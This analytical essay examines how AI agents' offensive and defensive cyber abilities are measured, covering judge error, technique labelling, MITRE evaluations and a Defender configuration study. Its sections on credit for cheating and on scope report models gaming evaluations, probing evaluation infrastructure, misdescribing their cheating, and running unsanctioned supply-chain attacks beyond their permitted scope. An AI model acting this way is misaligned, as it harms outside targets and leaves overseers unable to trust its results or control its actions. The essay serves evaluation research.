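measured score = s · (1 − r) + (1 − s) · a

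Suppose two agents each complete 60% of their steps, and a different model judges each agent. The first judge is strict, rejecting 10% of completed steps and accepting 2% of failed ones, so its agent scores 55%. The second is more lenient and rejects only 2% of completed steps but accepts 20% of failed ones, so its agent scores 67%. The 12-point gap comes entirely from the judges' different error rates.

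Because the agent and the judge are the same model, they may also share blind spots. If the model doesn't know that a certain tool prints a success message too early, it could make the same mistake in both roles. The study contains some evidence against this, though. In the run where Sonnet 4.5 carried on as if it had credentials, the same model, judging against a written criterion, had correctly marked the credential tasks as unmet.

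A wrong verdict affects the agent's later actions as well as its score, because the planner uses verdicts to decide whether to move on, try again or stop. The agent wastes time and tokens if a successful step is rejected, and continues without something it needs if a failed step is accepted. In the run that took nine attempts to install a remote-control program, the judge rejected some attempts for lack of evidence that the program was running. A more lenient judge might have ended the step sooner, correctly or not. Regrading the published logs could correct the verdicts, but it could not change how the agent responded to them during the run.

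Mamun and colleagues checked every verdict in the runs that followed an expert's plan and report that the verdicts matched the criteria. They give no rate of agreement, and they didn't check the two modes in which the agent planned for itself. Those modes needed checking more, because the agent set its own tasks and, in at least one of them, its own criteria for success. They also concede that the judge was "prone to both false rejections and insufficient acceptances", and they list ambiguous verdicts among the problems in the expert-plan runs too. These problems are hard to reconcile with the report that the verdicts matched the criteria, and the claim of "deterministic outcome verification" is too strong.

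Using the same judge for all models would remove most of the problem. The judge might still favor transcripts from its own model family, so people would need to check a random sample of its verdicts for every model and mode. The testers should publish the rates of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately, because overall agreement can be nearly meaningless. If agents fail 90% of their steps, a judge that rejects everything agrees with a perfect human grader 90% of the time. AISI has published a statistical framework for assessing how reliable such judges are.

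### Which technique an action counts as

To measure technique coverage, testers must also decide which ATT&CK technique each successful action represents. They can disagree about this even when they are certain that the action succeeded.

In Mamun and colleagues' second scenario, the agent searches a workstation and finds an administrator's archive. Searching a disk for interesting files fits File and Directory Discovery, a technique under the discovery tactic. If the agent is looking for passwords, the search also fits Credentials In Files, a sub-technique under the credential access tactic. The commands and output could be the same either way, so the labeller has to infer the agent's purpose, which the agent may never have written down. If the testers accept both labels, the agent earns credit for two techniques and two tactics from one search.

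A task's name can also suggest the wrong label, as with the supposed discovery step in the first scenario. Similarly, the signal for the second scenario's "Password reuse and lateral movement" step is a program running with higher privileges on a machine where the agent already had a program running. This shows privilege escalation but no movement to another machine.

The available figures on labelling are weak evidence of its accuracy. In Choi and colleagues' tests, Sonnet 4.5's plans had a 74% match with the incident reports, but the mismatches could include both wrong labels and steps that the reports didn't mention. The human check of Opus 4.6's labels in *Synthetic APTs* can catch obvious mistakes, but it isn't an independent second opinion because the reviewer has already seen the model's answer.

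A proper measurement would have two analysts label the same actions separately and then correct their agreement for chance. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of actions on which the analysts agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose they agree on 80 of 100 actions, and each analyst uses the same discovery label for half of the actions and spreads the rest thinly over many other labels. They would agree by chance on about 25% of actions, so κ is (0.80 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.73. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

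Even a fairly accurate labeller can greatly inflate coverage, because coverage counts a technique as soon as it appears once. Suppose an agent runs 50 successful commands, all of one technique, and the labeller is right 90% of the time. About five commands get a wrong label. If those labels all differ, the agent gets credit for six techniques instead of one. The inflation grows with the number of commands, so an agent that works longer may seem to have a wider repertoire. Testers can prevent most of this by requiring a separate validation signal for each technique before they count it.

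### FrontierCyber

Testers can avoid labels by letting the agent choose its route and scoring what it achieves. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, does this in FrontierCyber, which it first released in June 2026. FrontierCyber isn't adversary emulation, because the agent doesn't imitate a documented attacker, but designers of emulation benchmarks could use most of its verification methods.

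Irregular's *FrontierCyber* tests agents against real systems, including phones, routers, databases and hosted software. The systems keep their normal defences where possible, and Irregular plants no vulnerabilities. *FrontierCyber* defines each challenge by its environment (the system under attack), its objective and its configuration, which covers the agent's starting position, tools, information and budget. In one challenge, the agent controls a phone app without special permissions and has to steal a file from the downloads folder. All models start from the same position with the same objective but may take any route.

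#### Markers, partial credit and graders

A full solution requires proof from the system itself, normally a hidden flag that the agent can obtain only by achieving the objective. The flag proves success only under the test's configuration, which may be easier to attack than a real target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a run in which the model exploited a browser flaw to run its own code. The browser's sandbox, which normally confines such code, was off, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to take over the browser completely.

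Irregular also plants markers, such as distinctive files and database entries, to detect partial progress. One marker is an app with a unique name, installed on a phone that the agent is attacking through the browser. A browser has no legitimate way to find out which apps are installed, so if the name appears in the agent's reasoning, the agent has very probably bypassed the browser's restrictions, even if it never completes the challenge.

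This marker works only if the model writes the name down. Models differ in how much of their reasoning they write out, so two agents could make the same progress and receive different credit. If the phone can log every attempt to read the list of apps, scoring from that log would be less affected by this difference.

Irregular gives partial credit for finding a promising point of attack, reaching a useful intermediate state, discovering a real vulnerability, building a component of an exploit or combining several steps. It records this credit separately from full solutions, so an agent can't make up for a missing flag with partial results, as it could if the benchmark averaged everything into a single score.

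Software checks the flags and markers. Experts assess whatever needs interpretation, such as an incomplete chain of exploits, and a scoring agent helps them analyse the transcripts. Irregular calibrates this agent on a sample that experts have graded and doesn't let it override the software's check of a full solution. A lenient scoring agent therefore can't mark a failed challenge as solved, but it may still affect partial credit. Irregular's account of the design doesn't state how often the scoring agent and the experts agree.

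#### Difficulty estimates

Designers who plant a vulnerability know roughly how hard it is to find, but when none is planted, Irregular has to estimate the difficulty before any model runs. The estimate is based on the programming language, how much of the code is visible, how closely others have examined it, the agent's initial privileges, the strength of the defences and the likely number of steps. For a phone or router, Irregular starts from the most similar piece of software and applies multipliers for the point of attack, the objective and the device's settings. Irregular then places each challenge in one of four difficulty bands and compares the estimates with the models' results.

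*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* has results for two OpenAI models on the same 226 challenges.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Challenges solved in total | 34 | 86 |

The bands didn't predict which challenges the models would solve. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the first three, and GPT-6 Astra solved a larger share of the hard challenges than of the medium ones. Chance may explain part of this if the bands contain few challenges. Some of what makes a system hard for people, such as large amounts of unreadable code, may also matter less to a model. Either way, the results undermine Irregular's definition of capability as the highest difficulty level a model can reach. The increase from 34 to 86 is better evidence of progress because it doesn't depend on the bands.

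#### Version snapshots

Real systems change, so Irregular ties each evaluation to a snapshot that specifies the challenges, software versions, objectives, configurations, checks, scoring rules and date. A snapshot may include the latest version of a program or an old version with a known flaw. Irregular marks the two kinds separately because finding an unknown flaw and exploiting a known one are different abilities.

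Even a fixed snapshot can become easier. If somebody publishes a flaw in one of its programs in July, a model tested in September may look the flaw up or know it from training, while a model tested in June had to discover it. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* summarizes Irregular's rule: compare scores only "inside the same snapshot at the same moment". Irregular reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra faced the same snapshot but doesn't give the dates of their runs, which its rule requires.

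### Credit for cheating

An agent can produce a genuine validation signal by illegitimate means. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, defines cheating in its software tasks as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

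METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. The result depends almost entirely on how METR scores the attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
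| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Emulation benchmarks must also choose how to count runs in which the agent cheats. An agent might reach the objective honestly in 8 of 20 runs, reach it by cheating in 4 and fail in 8. Its success rate would be 40% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 50% if the testers discard the 4 runs with cheating.

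Counting cheating as failure, which is METR's standard practice, can underestimate the model, because it might have found an honest solution if it had kept trying. Counting it as success credits the model with an ability it didn't show. Discarding the cheating runs makes the test easier if models cheat mainly on the tasks they find hardest, and in METR's case it removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting cheating as failure is therefore the best default, provided the testers publish the number of cheating runs. They can then close the loophole and repeat those runs to find out whether the model can succeed without it.

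Testers first have to notice when a model cheats. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes tests in which models had to recover flags. A monitoring model searched the transcripts for cheating and found attempts by every model tested. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the share of runs with attempted cheating ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems that weren't targets and probing the evaluation software for the answer. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some attempts. It also reviews transcripts by hand and believes that no successful cheating has inflated its published results.

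Asking the models about their cheating was much less reliable. Their answers didn't consistently disclose it, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also incomplete. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 left no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions.

One of AISI's tasks was impossible to solve because of a configuration error, and a model tried to break into the evaluation infrastructure instead. Testers could deliberately include a few impossible tasks in a securely isolated range. Any flag an agent submitted for one of these tasks would be a false positive, so they would test the validation signal as well as the agent.

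It isn't always obvious what counts as cheating in a hacking test. The models on Zero Energy used a misconfigured router, which would count as cheating under a literal reading of METR's definition. But real networks also have misconfigured routers, and finding one is part of an intruder's job. AISI reasonably counted these runs as solved and disclosed the error. Whether the agent stayed within the scope it was given is a better criterion than whether it did what the designers expected.

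### Actions outside the permitted scope

Judging whether an agent's action was in scope requires instructions that state the scope clearly. In July 2026, AISI gave agents internet access during a cyber test, partly so that they could download tools. OpenAI explains that the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they couldn't, but did not specify how they could use the internet. GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the range. AISI considers the gap in the instructions a possible contributing cause. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the wider incident as sustained action against real people and organisations.

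Unclear instructions are a reason not to treat a departure from scope as deliberate disobedience, but they don't justify giving credit for it. Suppose an agent completes three of eight steps, takes a password from a machine the instructions exclude, and uses it to complete the other five. Because those five steps depend on access the agent had no permission to obtain, the fairest score is 3/8, without end-to-end success, plus a record that the agent left its scope. Someone assessing risk still needs to know about the last five steps, because they are evidence of what the agent can do when it ignores its limits.

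In September 2026, AISI published a test that measured how often AI agents went outside their scope. AISI gave the agents difficult security tasks in a simulation and switched off the safeguards that normally block attacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports how often each model completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that others rely on, against targets outside its scope. GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. If testers counted only recovered flags, some of these runs could look like ordinary successes.

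Clearer instructions helped, but GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target after AISI specified that only the listed local systems were in scope. AISI's technical report, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), finds that the model frequently reasoned about the scope and still often went beyond it, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain all of these cases.

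GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, while the other two models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A scoring rule that rewarded agents for asking would therefore have favoured GPT-6 Astra, the model that left its scope most often. AISI's main reservation is that a model may behave differently when it notices signs of a simulation. The 29.2% is therefore not an estimate of how often the model would leave its scope on a real network.

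## Emulated attacks as a test of defending agents

Testers can also run a known attack on a cyber range and score an AI agent on how well it detects the attack, stops it or both. The list of attack steps serves as an answer key, but it leaves out legitimate activity, which makes up most of what happens on a working network. A defending agent can do harm by reacting to that activity as if it were an attack.

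### Measures for a defending agent

Detection recall by technique is the share of the attack's techniques that the agent correctly reported:

detection recall = techniques detected / techniques carried out

The false-alarm rate covers the legitimate activity on the network:

false-alarm rate = legitimate actions reported as attacks / all legitimate actions

False alarms can far outnumber real ones even when the false-alarm rate is very low, because legitimate actions are so numerous. Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, cite a four-year study of security operations centres, the teams that monitor organisations' networks. Analysts received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, and only about 0.01%, or 2 to 13 a day, came from real attacks.

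Time to detection runs from the first attack step to the agent's first correct alarm. Time to containment runs from the same step until the attacker can make no further progress. A missed attack has neither, so an average over the detected attacks favours agents that miss the hard ones. If an agent detects only the five easy attacks out of ten, after 2 minutes each, it averages 2 minutes. An agent that detects those just as quickly and the five hard ones after 20 minutes each averages 11 minutes, although it is the better defender. Testers should therefore publish the number of missed attacks next to the average.

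Damage to normal service is the share of legitimate work that the defence prevented, measured for instance in hours of machine use. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the defending agent can add firewall rules, end suspicious processes, change credentials, cut machines off from the network and set up decoys. All of these except the decoys can also interrupt legitimate work.

#### An agent that blocks everything

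Suppose testers run ten attack steps, each with a different technique, on the three-machine network during an eight-hour day. They run each step separately, so blocking one doesn't prevent the next. Staff and ordinary software carry out 990 legitimate actions on the same day. One agent reports and blocks every action. A selective agent reports what it finds suspicious and cuts off one workstation for two hours. An idle agent does nothing.

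| Measure | Blocks everything | Selective | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection recall by technique | 100% (10 of 10) | 70% (7 of 10) | 0% |
| False-alarm rate | 100% (990 of 990) | 0.5% (5 of 990) | 0% |
| Time to detection | 0 minutes | 12 minutes | Never |
| Time to containment | 0 minutes | 25 minutes | Never |
| Machine hours lost | 100% (24 of 24) | 8% (2 of 24) | 0% |

The agent that blocks everything would rank first on a benchmark that reported only recall and speed, because it has full technique coverage and the best possible times, but it stops everyone in the company from working. The selective agent's false-alarm rate is less impressive than it looks, because 5 of its 12 alarms were false.

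Combining the five measures into one score would require putting a value on each lost hour, and that value differs between a hospital and a software company. Publishing the measures separately is better because each organisation can then decide what it can tolerate.

Real agents can make milder versions of the same mistake. *OpenSec* (2026), a benchmark for agents that respond to security incidents, reports that GPT-5.2 began containment at the fourth step, before the attacker moved to another machine, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 investigated for 70% of the episode before acting. Faster containment only helps if the agent contains the right things. *OpenSec* gives the hypothetical example of a model that classifies 94% of alerts correctly but still takes action on 97% of them. Attackers could exploit such a model by planting evidence that leads it to shut down healthy machines.

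One precaution is to separate investigation from action. In *PocketAgents* (2026), the agents write structured reports, and a data file for each agent limits what its reports may request. Testers can then score whether the agent recognised an attack separately from whether it was right to intervene.

### MITRE's evaluations of security products

MITRE has used emulated attacks to test commercial security products since 2018. It says earlier testing methods varied so much that buyers struggled to compare the results. Vendors take part voluntarily, mostly with endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, which monitor an organisation's computers, raise alarms and can block activity they identify as malicious.

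*Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) analysed the first four rounds, which cover 37 vendors and about 16,400 detections. In a detection test, the attack runs to the end without interference, and MITRE records what the product showed for every step. The lowest useful category is telemetry, meaning the product recorded the event without classifying it. Above that are alarms that flag the event as malicious, alarms that also identify the tactic, and alarms that identify the technique too. MITRE marks alarms that came late or required a configuration change. In a protection test, which MITRE added later, the product may block the attack, and MITRE records the step at which it does so.

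MITRE publishes these results without ranking the vendors. MITRE Engenuity's *Articulate Your Capabilities with ATT&CK Evaluations* describes the programme as a collaboration with each vendor rather than a competitive analysis, since each vendor approaches detection differently. MITRE (2025) adds that organisations should use the results to find the product that fits their needs. This is reasonable, because a single ranking would hide the trade-offs between the measures, but it leaves much of the interpretation to the vendors' marketing departments.

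#### When coverage stands in for quality

The company CrowdStrike, for example, claimed 100% detection coverage of the 20 steps in the 2020 round. Shen and colleagues point out that these steps consist of 174 substeps. CrowdStrike's product recorded 152 of them but raised alarms for only 64. Its coverage was therefore 100%, 87% or 37%, depending on whether one counts steps, recorded substeps or alarms.

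Technique coverage also varied with the procedure. Every product recorded the technique Archive Collected Data (packing up stolen files) in the 2020 round, but only one of 30 did in the 2022 round. Shen and colleagues conclude that a technique is too coarse a unit for measuring detection.

Virkud, Inam and colleagues, in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, examined the detection rules in three products instead of the products' test results. The rules covered between 48% and 55% of ATT&CK's techniques. In the two products whose rules had risk scores, coverage fell to 25% and 26% without the rules the vendors rated as low or medium risk. Analysts are less likely to act on alerts from those rules, so the higher figures overstate the protection customers get.

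None of the three products had a rule for 53 of the 191 techniques in that version of ATT&CK, often for good reason. Some of these techniques happen where a product can't observe them, as when an intruder reads a company's social media pages. Others look so much like ordinary work that a rule would mostly produce false alarms. A vendor that tried to cover every technique would probably make its product worse.

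The vendors also labelled the same threats differently. Virkud and colleagues compared rules for 37 threats that at least two products named, such as particular malicious programs and attacker groups. Rules for the same behaviour often had different technique labels, each defensible. A benchmark for defending agents should therefore score whether the agent found the right event on the right machine separately from whether it chose the expected label. Otherwise an agent could lose points for a correct detection.

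#### Noise and false alarms in later rounds

Shen and colleagues could not compare false alarms or measure response times, because MITRE had not published the necessary data. MITRE has since partly fixed this. According to Forrester's *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, the 2024 round added harmless background activity, tracked false positives and counted each product's alerts. Some vendors had previously issued thousands of alerts in a single scenario, a strategy that raises coverage much as blocking everything does.

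The 2025 round included a protection test with no attack. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that three of the 11 products blocked legitimate activity in this test. MITRE dropped another test, on tampering with the systems that verify users' identities, because the attack was too difficult to distinguish from legitimate administration. Designers of tests for AI defenders will face the same problem, since they can't fairly mark an alarm as right or wrong if the evidence fits both an attack and legitimate administration.

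The number of vendors fell from 19 in 2024 to 11 in 2025. Microsoft did not take part in 2025, so that round has no results for Microsoft Defender XDR, the product that Prinos and Brush gave to their AI defenders.

### Two language models configure Microsoft Defender

In their June 2026 study, Prinos and Brush tested agents that choose a security product's settings between attacks. These agents don't respond to an intruder in real time, so the study measures preparation more than reaction.

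The test network was an extended version of Game of Active Directory, a practice network from the security company Orange Cyberdefense. It had seven Windows machines and one Linux machine, in three Windows domains. The attacker was NodeZero, a commercial program that carries out multi-step penetration tests without human direction. Both authors work for Horizon3.ai, which makes NodeZero. The defending agents used either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Foundation-Sec-8B, a small model that Cisco trained for security work.

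Each trial started with NodeZero attacking the unprotected configuration. Software matched NodeZero's record of its actions with Defender's logs and gave the result to the agent, which then chose from 26 controls. The agent could set most of these to block, log only or stay off. The software deployed the agent's choices if they were within budget and did not increase the attacker's expected gain; otherwise it looked for an acceptable alternative. Then NodeZero attacked again.

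Each change used part of the agent's budget for the round, and the amount represented the risk to normal service. Microsoft advises customers to observe a control for 30 days before letting it block anything, so switching a control directly from off to block used half of the budget. Prinos and Brush had to assume this amount because the network had no staff whose work a bad setting could interrupt, so the study can't show whether either model chose settings that a real company could tolerate.

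The trials were run in four pairs, and the two models in each pair shared a baseline attack. The table compares that baseline with the last attack of each trial. Automatic blocks are those Defender's own response system made without instructions from the agent.

| Pair | Model | Controls set to block at the end | Attack events prevented | Automatic blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 2.6% → 0.8% | 991 → 305 |
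| 1 | Foundation-Sec-8B | 3 | 2.6% → 15.4% | 991 → 303 |
| 2 | Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 0% → 10.3% | 111 → 387 |
| 2 | Foundation-Sec-8B | 3 | 0% → 0% | 111 → 86 |
| 3 | Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2.9% → 2.3% | 2 → 2 |
| 3 | Foundation-Sec-8B | 3 | 2.9% → 2.9% | 2 → 12 |
| 4 | Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 3.2% → 2.2% | 71 → 34 |
| 4 | Foundation-Sec-8B | 0 | 3.2% → 3.8% | 71 → 924 |

The second pair undermines the first pair's apparent evidence that Foundation-Sec-8B was the better defender. Both models ended the second pair with the same three controls set to block, yet the final attacks had prevention rates of 10.3% and 0%. In the fourth pair, the number of automatic blocks rose thirteenfold although Foundation-Sec-8B switched on no protection. The share of attack events that Defender detected is no more informative, because it was already at least 95.7% in every baseline attack.

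The models' choices were also too similar to distinguish one model from another. Six of the eight trials ended with the same three controls selected, although in one of the six, Sonnet 4.6 had set two of the controls only to log. Every trial stopped because the software had no more candidates to offer, so the similarity may be due as much to the software as to the models.

#### The lessons that Prinos and Brush put first

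Prinos and Brush present three lessons about measurement as their study's main contribution and don't claim to have found the better defender. The results support that emphasis.

Prinos and Brush recommend tracing every block to the control that caused it. Across all attacks after the baselines, the rules that the agents deployed produced 51 of 4,758 blocks, or about 1%. Microsoft Defender's automatic response, which they left at its default setting, produced the rest. A score that counted every block would therefore have credited the agents almost entirely for Microsoft's work. Switching off the automatic response would isolate the agents' contribution but make the test less like a real company's network, so they suggest reporting both contributions side by side and running separate experiments without the automatic response.

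They also warn that Defender's logs suit analysts better than experimenters. When the same process triggers a rule repeatedly, Defender may report it only once an hour. Defender recorded no block within 60 seconds of a matching attack action for either of the agents' two main rules, and the typical gap was between 8 and 24 minutes. Time to detection calculated from these records might therefore reflect the reporting schedule.

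Recall is equally easy to misread. The rule for detecting credential theft from memory triggered 55 times, while NodeZero made 370 attempts to extract credentials, for an apparent recall of 15%. But ordinary Windows and cloud-management processes caused most or all of those 55 events (the paper gives two different breakdowns), so the rule may have caught almost none of the attempts. The rule for detecting remote commands triggered 47 times for 66 attack actions, and many of these events did come from processes that NodeZero had started.

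Prinos and Brush checked Defender's records against NodeZero's own account of which actions had failed. They report that Defender's logs omitted 2 of the 15 interventions that NodeZero detected (13%). The sample is far too small for a reliable rate, but the method is sound because it uses evidence from outside the product under test.

Their last lesson is that the product's behaviour changed during the experiment. Two baseline attacks, run two days apart without any controls from the agents, led to 111 and 991 automatic blocks. Alerts left over from earlier attacks were part of the problem. In early trials, they raised the machines' risk ratings until Defender blocked NodeZero almost immediately, so the results were nearly empty. Resetting the machines didn't help, because the alerts were stored in Microsoft's cloud. Prinos and Brush began clearing them fully after the second pair.

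The automatic response also concentrated on the user account through which NodeZero first entered the network. It contained essentially no other accounts, even though NodeZero used many. The results might have been quite different with another starting account.

### Scripted and autonomous attackers

NodeZero was another source of variation. It doesn't always take the same route, and the last attacks in the eight trials produced between 560 and 4,260 events. A scripted attacker, such as a Caldera operation with a fixed order, repeats the same steps for every defender, so testers can attribute differences in recall to the defenders with much more confidence.

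A recorded attack is even more repeatable, because every agent searches the same evidence. In *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026) ask agents to find the malicious events in raw Windows logs. The logs contain traces of 106 attack procedures, covering 86 sub-techniques under 12 tactics. Agents cannot change the recorded attack, so the benchmark measures detection but not containment.

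Live scripts have a related weakness. If the defender blocks the third of ten steps, the testers must either stop, which leaves seven steps untested, or continue as if the step had not been blocked. MITRE's 2024 protection tests avoided this with short sequences of techniques that attackers often use together, so a product that blocked one sequence was still tested on the others.

When an attack is split up, the defender sees less context. In the 2022 round, four protection tests used parts of what had been one continuous attack in the detection test. Of the 22 products, 16, 12, 15 and 20 blocked the four parts, respectively, compared with 21 in each of two tests that began with an initial intrusion. Shen and colleagues attribute much of the drop to the missing context, but the comparison doesn't prove this because some of the isolated steps were also stealthier.

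Vendors or developers can also tune a defender to an attack script they have seen. MITRE's evaluations allow a day for configuration changes and retests, which helps vendors improve their products. An AI agent's retest result is evidence of how well its developers could adapt it to that attack, but weak evidence of how it would handle a new one.

An autonomous attacker looks for another route when the defender blocks the first, so it tests whether containment holds and makes it harder to tune a defender to a known attack. But each defender faces a different attack, as in *Synthetic APTs*.

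This makes recall difficult to compare. Suppose an autonomous attacker uses ten techniques against one agent, which detects six but fails to stop the attacker from taking over the domain. Against another agent, the attacker uses only five techniques before losing its last foothold, and the agent detects three. Both agents have a recall of 60%, although only the second protects the network.

Scripts and recordings are therefore better for measuring recall and false alarms. Autonomous attackers are better for measuring time to containment, damage to service and whether the attacker reached its objective, provided that each defender faces several attacks. Testers can also record the autonomous attacks and give every agent the same logs, creating a detection test with less predictable behaviour than a script.

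### Commercial ranges

Companies have begun to sell tests of this kind. Hack The Box, which runs hacking exercises for training, launched AI Range in December 2025 to test both attacking and defending agents. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that AI Range uses ATT&CK and other frameworks as benchmarks. According to Hack The Box's *Beyond demos* (2026), the platform logs every command, detection, alert and error, and scores agents on strategy, efficiency and adherence to security policies as well as success. The company gives no formula or weights there, so a customer can't tell how the platform would score an agent that blocks everything.

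Hack The Box has published clearer rules for testing attacking agents. In its *Benchmarking LLMs for cybersecurity* (2026), ten models each attempted ten web-security challenges ten times, with at most 100 turns per attempt. Only a correct flag earned credit. Help Net Security's *Hack The Box helps enterprises evaluate AI agents for cybersecurity roles* describes an October 2026 edition that scores customers' own agents for a particular job and passes or fails them in each environment, but the article doesn't give the pass mark.

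Cloud Range launched its AI Validation Range in September 2026. The range runs automated attack emulations in a simulated security operations centre and compares AI agents with human defenders. Help Net Security's *Cloud Range lets SOCs benchmark AI agents against human defenders* lists accuracy, consistency and risk among the range's measures but gives no definitions or results. The human comparison would be worth publishing because Prinos and Brush compared their two models only with each other, not with an experienced administrator working under the same budget.

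## What a coverage score shows about capability and risk

Suppose a laboratory reports that its agent covered 56% of the techniques of a feared hacking group, and a newspaper concludes that the agent is a danger to companies. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. An agent that succeeds with one procedure has command of the technique.
2. The techniques in the test represent real attacks.
3. Wider coverage means a greater ability to reach an attacker's objective.
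4. An agent's ability on a cyber range carries over to defended networks.

Interpreting a coverage score is mostly a question of construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure. A driving test can reliably show that someone can park but say little about how they drive at night. Similarly, testers can verify every step of an attack correctly and still publish a score that measures something narrower than the ability to attack.

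### One procedure and the whole technique

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to guess passwords on the same enterprise and military ranges where it later imitated five threat groups. On the enterprise range, it guessed the outer firewall's password within 15 minutes. On the military range, it made thousands of guesses and never found a valid password. The model and technique were the same both times, but the enterprise firewall had an obvious password, so the success was evidence more about the firewall than about the model's skill.

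One reply is that an attacker needs only one procedure that works, and a single verified success shows that an agent can carry out a technique at least once. A model that writes its own commands can also switch methods. On a 30-machine network in the same study, Opus 4.6 tried two exploits to gain higher privileges, but the machines were patched against them. It then gained the privileges by guessing a default password.

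Success with one procedure shows that an agent can carry out a technique in at least one way, but a company wants to know how the agent would do against its own machines, where that procedure may not work. Testing a few more procedures makes an agent that knows only some of them much less likely to pass. An agent that can carry out half of a technique's many procedures will pass a test of one randomly chosen procedure half the time, but it will pass a test that requires success with three only about one time in eight. Testers who can test only one procedure per technique should report that the agent succeeded with that procedure against that kind of target, not that it can carry out the technique in general.

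### The tested techniques and real attacks

ATT&CK records which techniques attackers use but not how often, so it gives benchmark designers little help in choosing representative ones. For attacks that involve AI, some of the best evidence on frequency comes from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These were only some of the accounts Anthropic banned, chosen because there was enough detail to identify the techniques used.

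The researchers summarised each account's activity, extracted the attack behaviour from the summary and matched it to version 18 of ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques and sub-techniques, covering all 14 tactics in that version. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, called ARiES, which combines the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The formula adds these components instead of multiplying them, so a user who builds working malware still gets points even if nobody has found a victim. The score therefore measures how much concern a case deserves and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

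Most users wanted help with preparation. Developing malware and other tools was the most common technique, seen in 69% of the accounts, and 65% used the model to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement.

3CB, MHBench and The Last Ones aren't representative of how people most often misuse AI, because they test a very different mix of tactics. 3CB has no task for resource development, the tactic that includes writing malware. Much of the work on MHBench and The Last Ones consists of getting from one machine to another.

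How often a technique is used is a poor guide to how much it should count in a test of dangerous abilities. The 54 accounts that used the model for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and Guru and colleagues found no better marker of a high-risk user than lateral movement. If testers weighted techniques by the share of accounts that used them, malware development would count more than ten times as much as lateral movement. An agent could then score well without being able to move beyond the first machine. Designers therefore have good reason to give extra weight to rare but harmful techniques, provided they don't present the score as an estimate of what a typical criminal would gain from the model.

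The connection between lateral movement and risk may be weaker than these averages suggest. Guru and colleagues place lateral movement among the activities with the highest risk weight, so part of the connection may be built into the score. The sample also includes only people who used Claude and got caught, which leaves out anyone who ran an open-weight model on a private machine. It records what people used Claude for but not whether their attacks worked.

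#### Whether attackers would use the ability

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that even a perfectly representative test would measure only part of the risk. A risk assessment normally covers what could go wrong, how often it is likely to happen and how bad the consequences would be. A benchmark identifies something that could go wrong and measures how reliably a model can do it, which helps to estimate how often it might happen.

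Whether attackers adopt a method depends partly on whether it saves them money, lets them attack more victims at once, requires less expertise and gets past existing defences. The consequences depend on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and whether it allows more people to attack.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. Language models can write convincing phishing messages, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in attacks in 2023, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit organisation, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service offering free domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that attackers probably weren't limited by their ability to write messages. They also cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers make their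 messages implausible so that only the most gullible people reply. If Herley is right, a benchmark that rewards convincing messages may be testing the wrong skill.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda concede that attackers may take time to adopt a new tool. Anthropic's later data fit this explanation. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the study to 56.1% in the second, although better detection may account for some of the increase. A benchmark can therefore warn of misuse before it happens.

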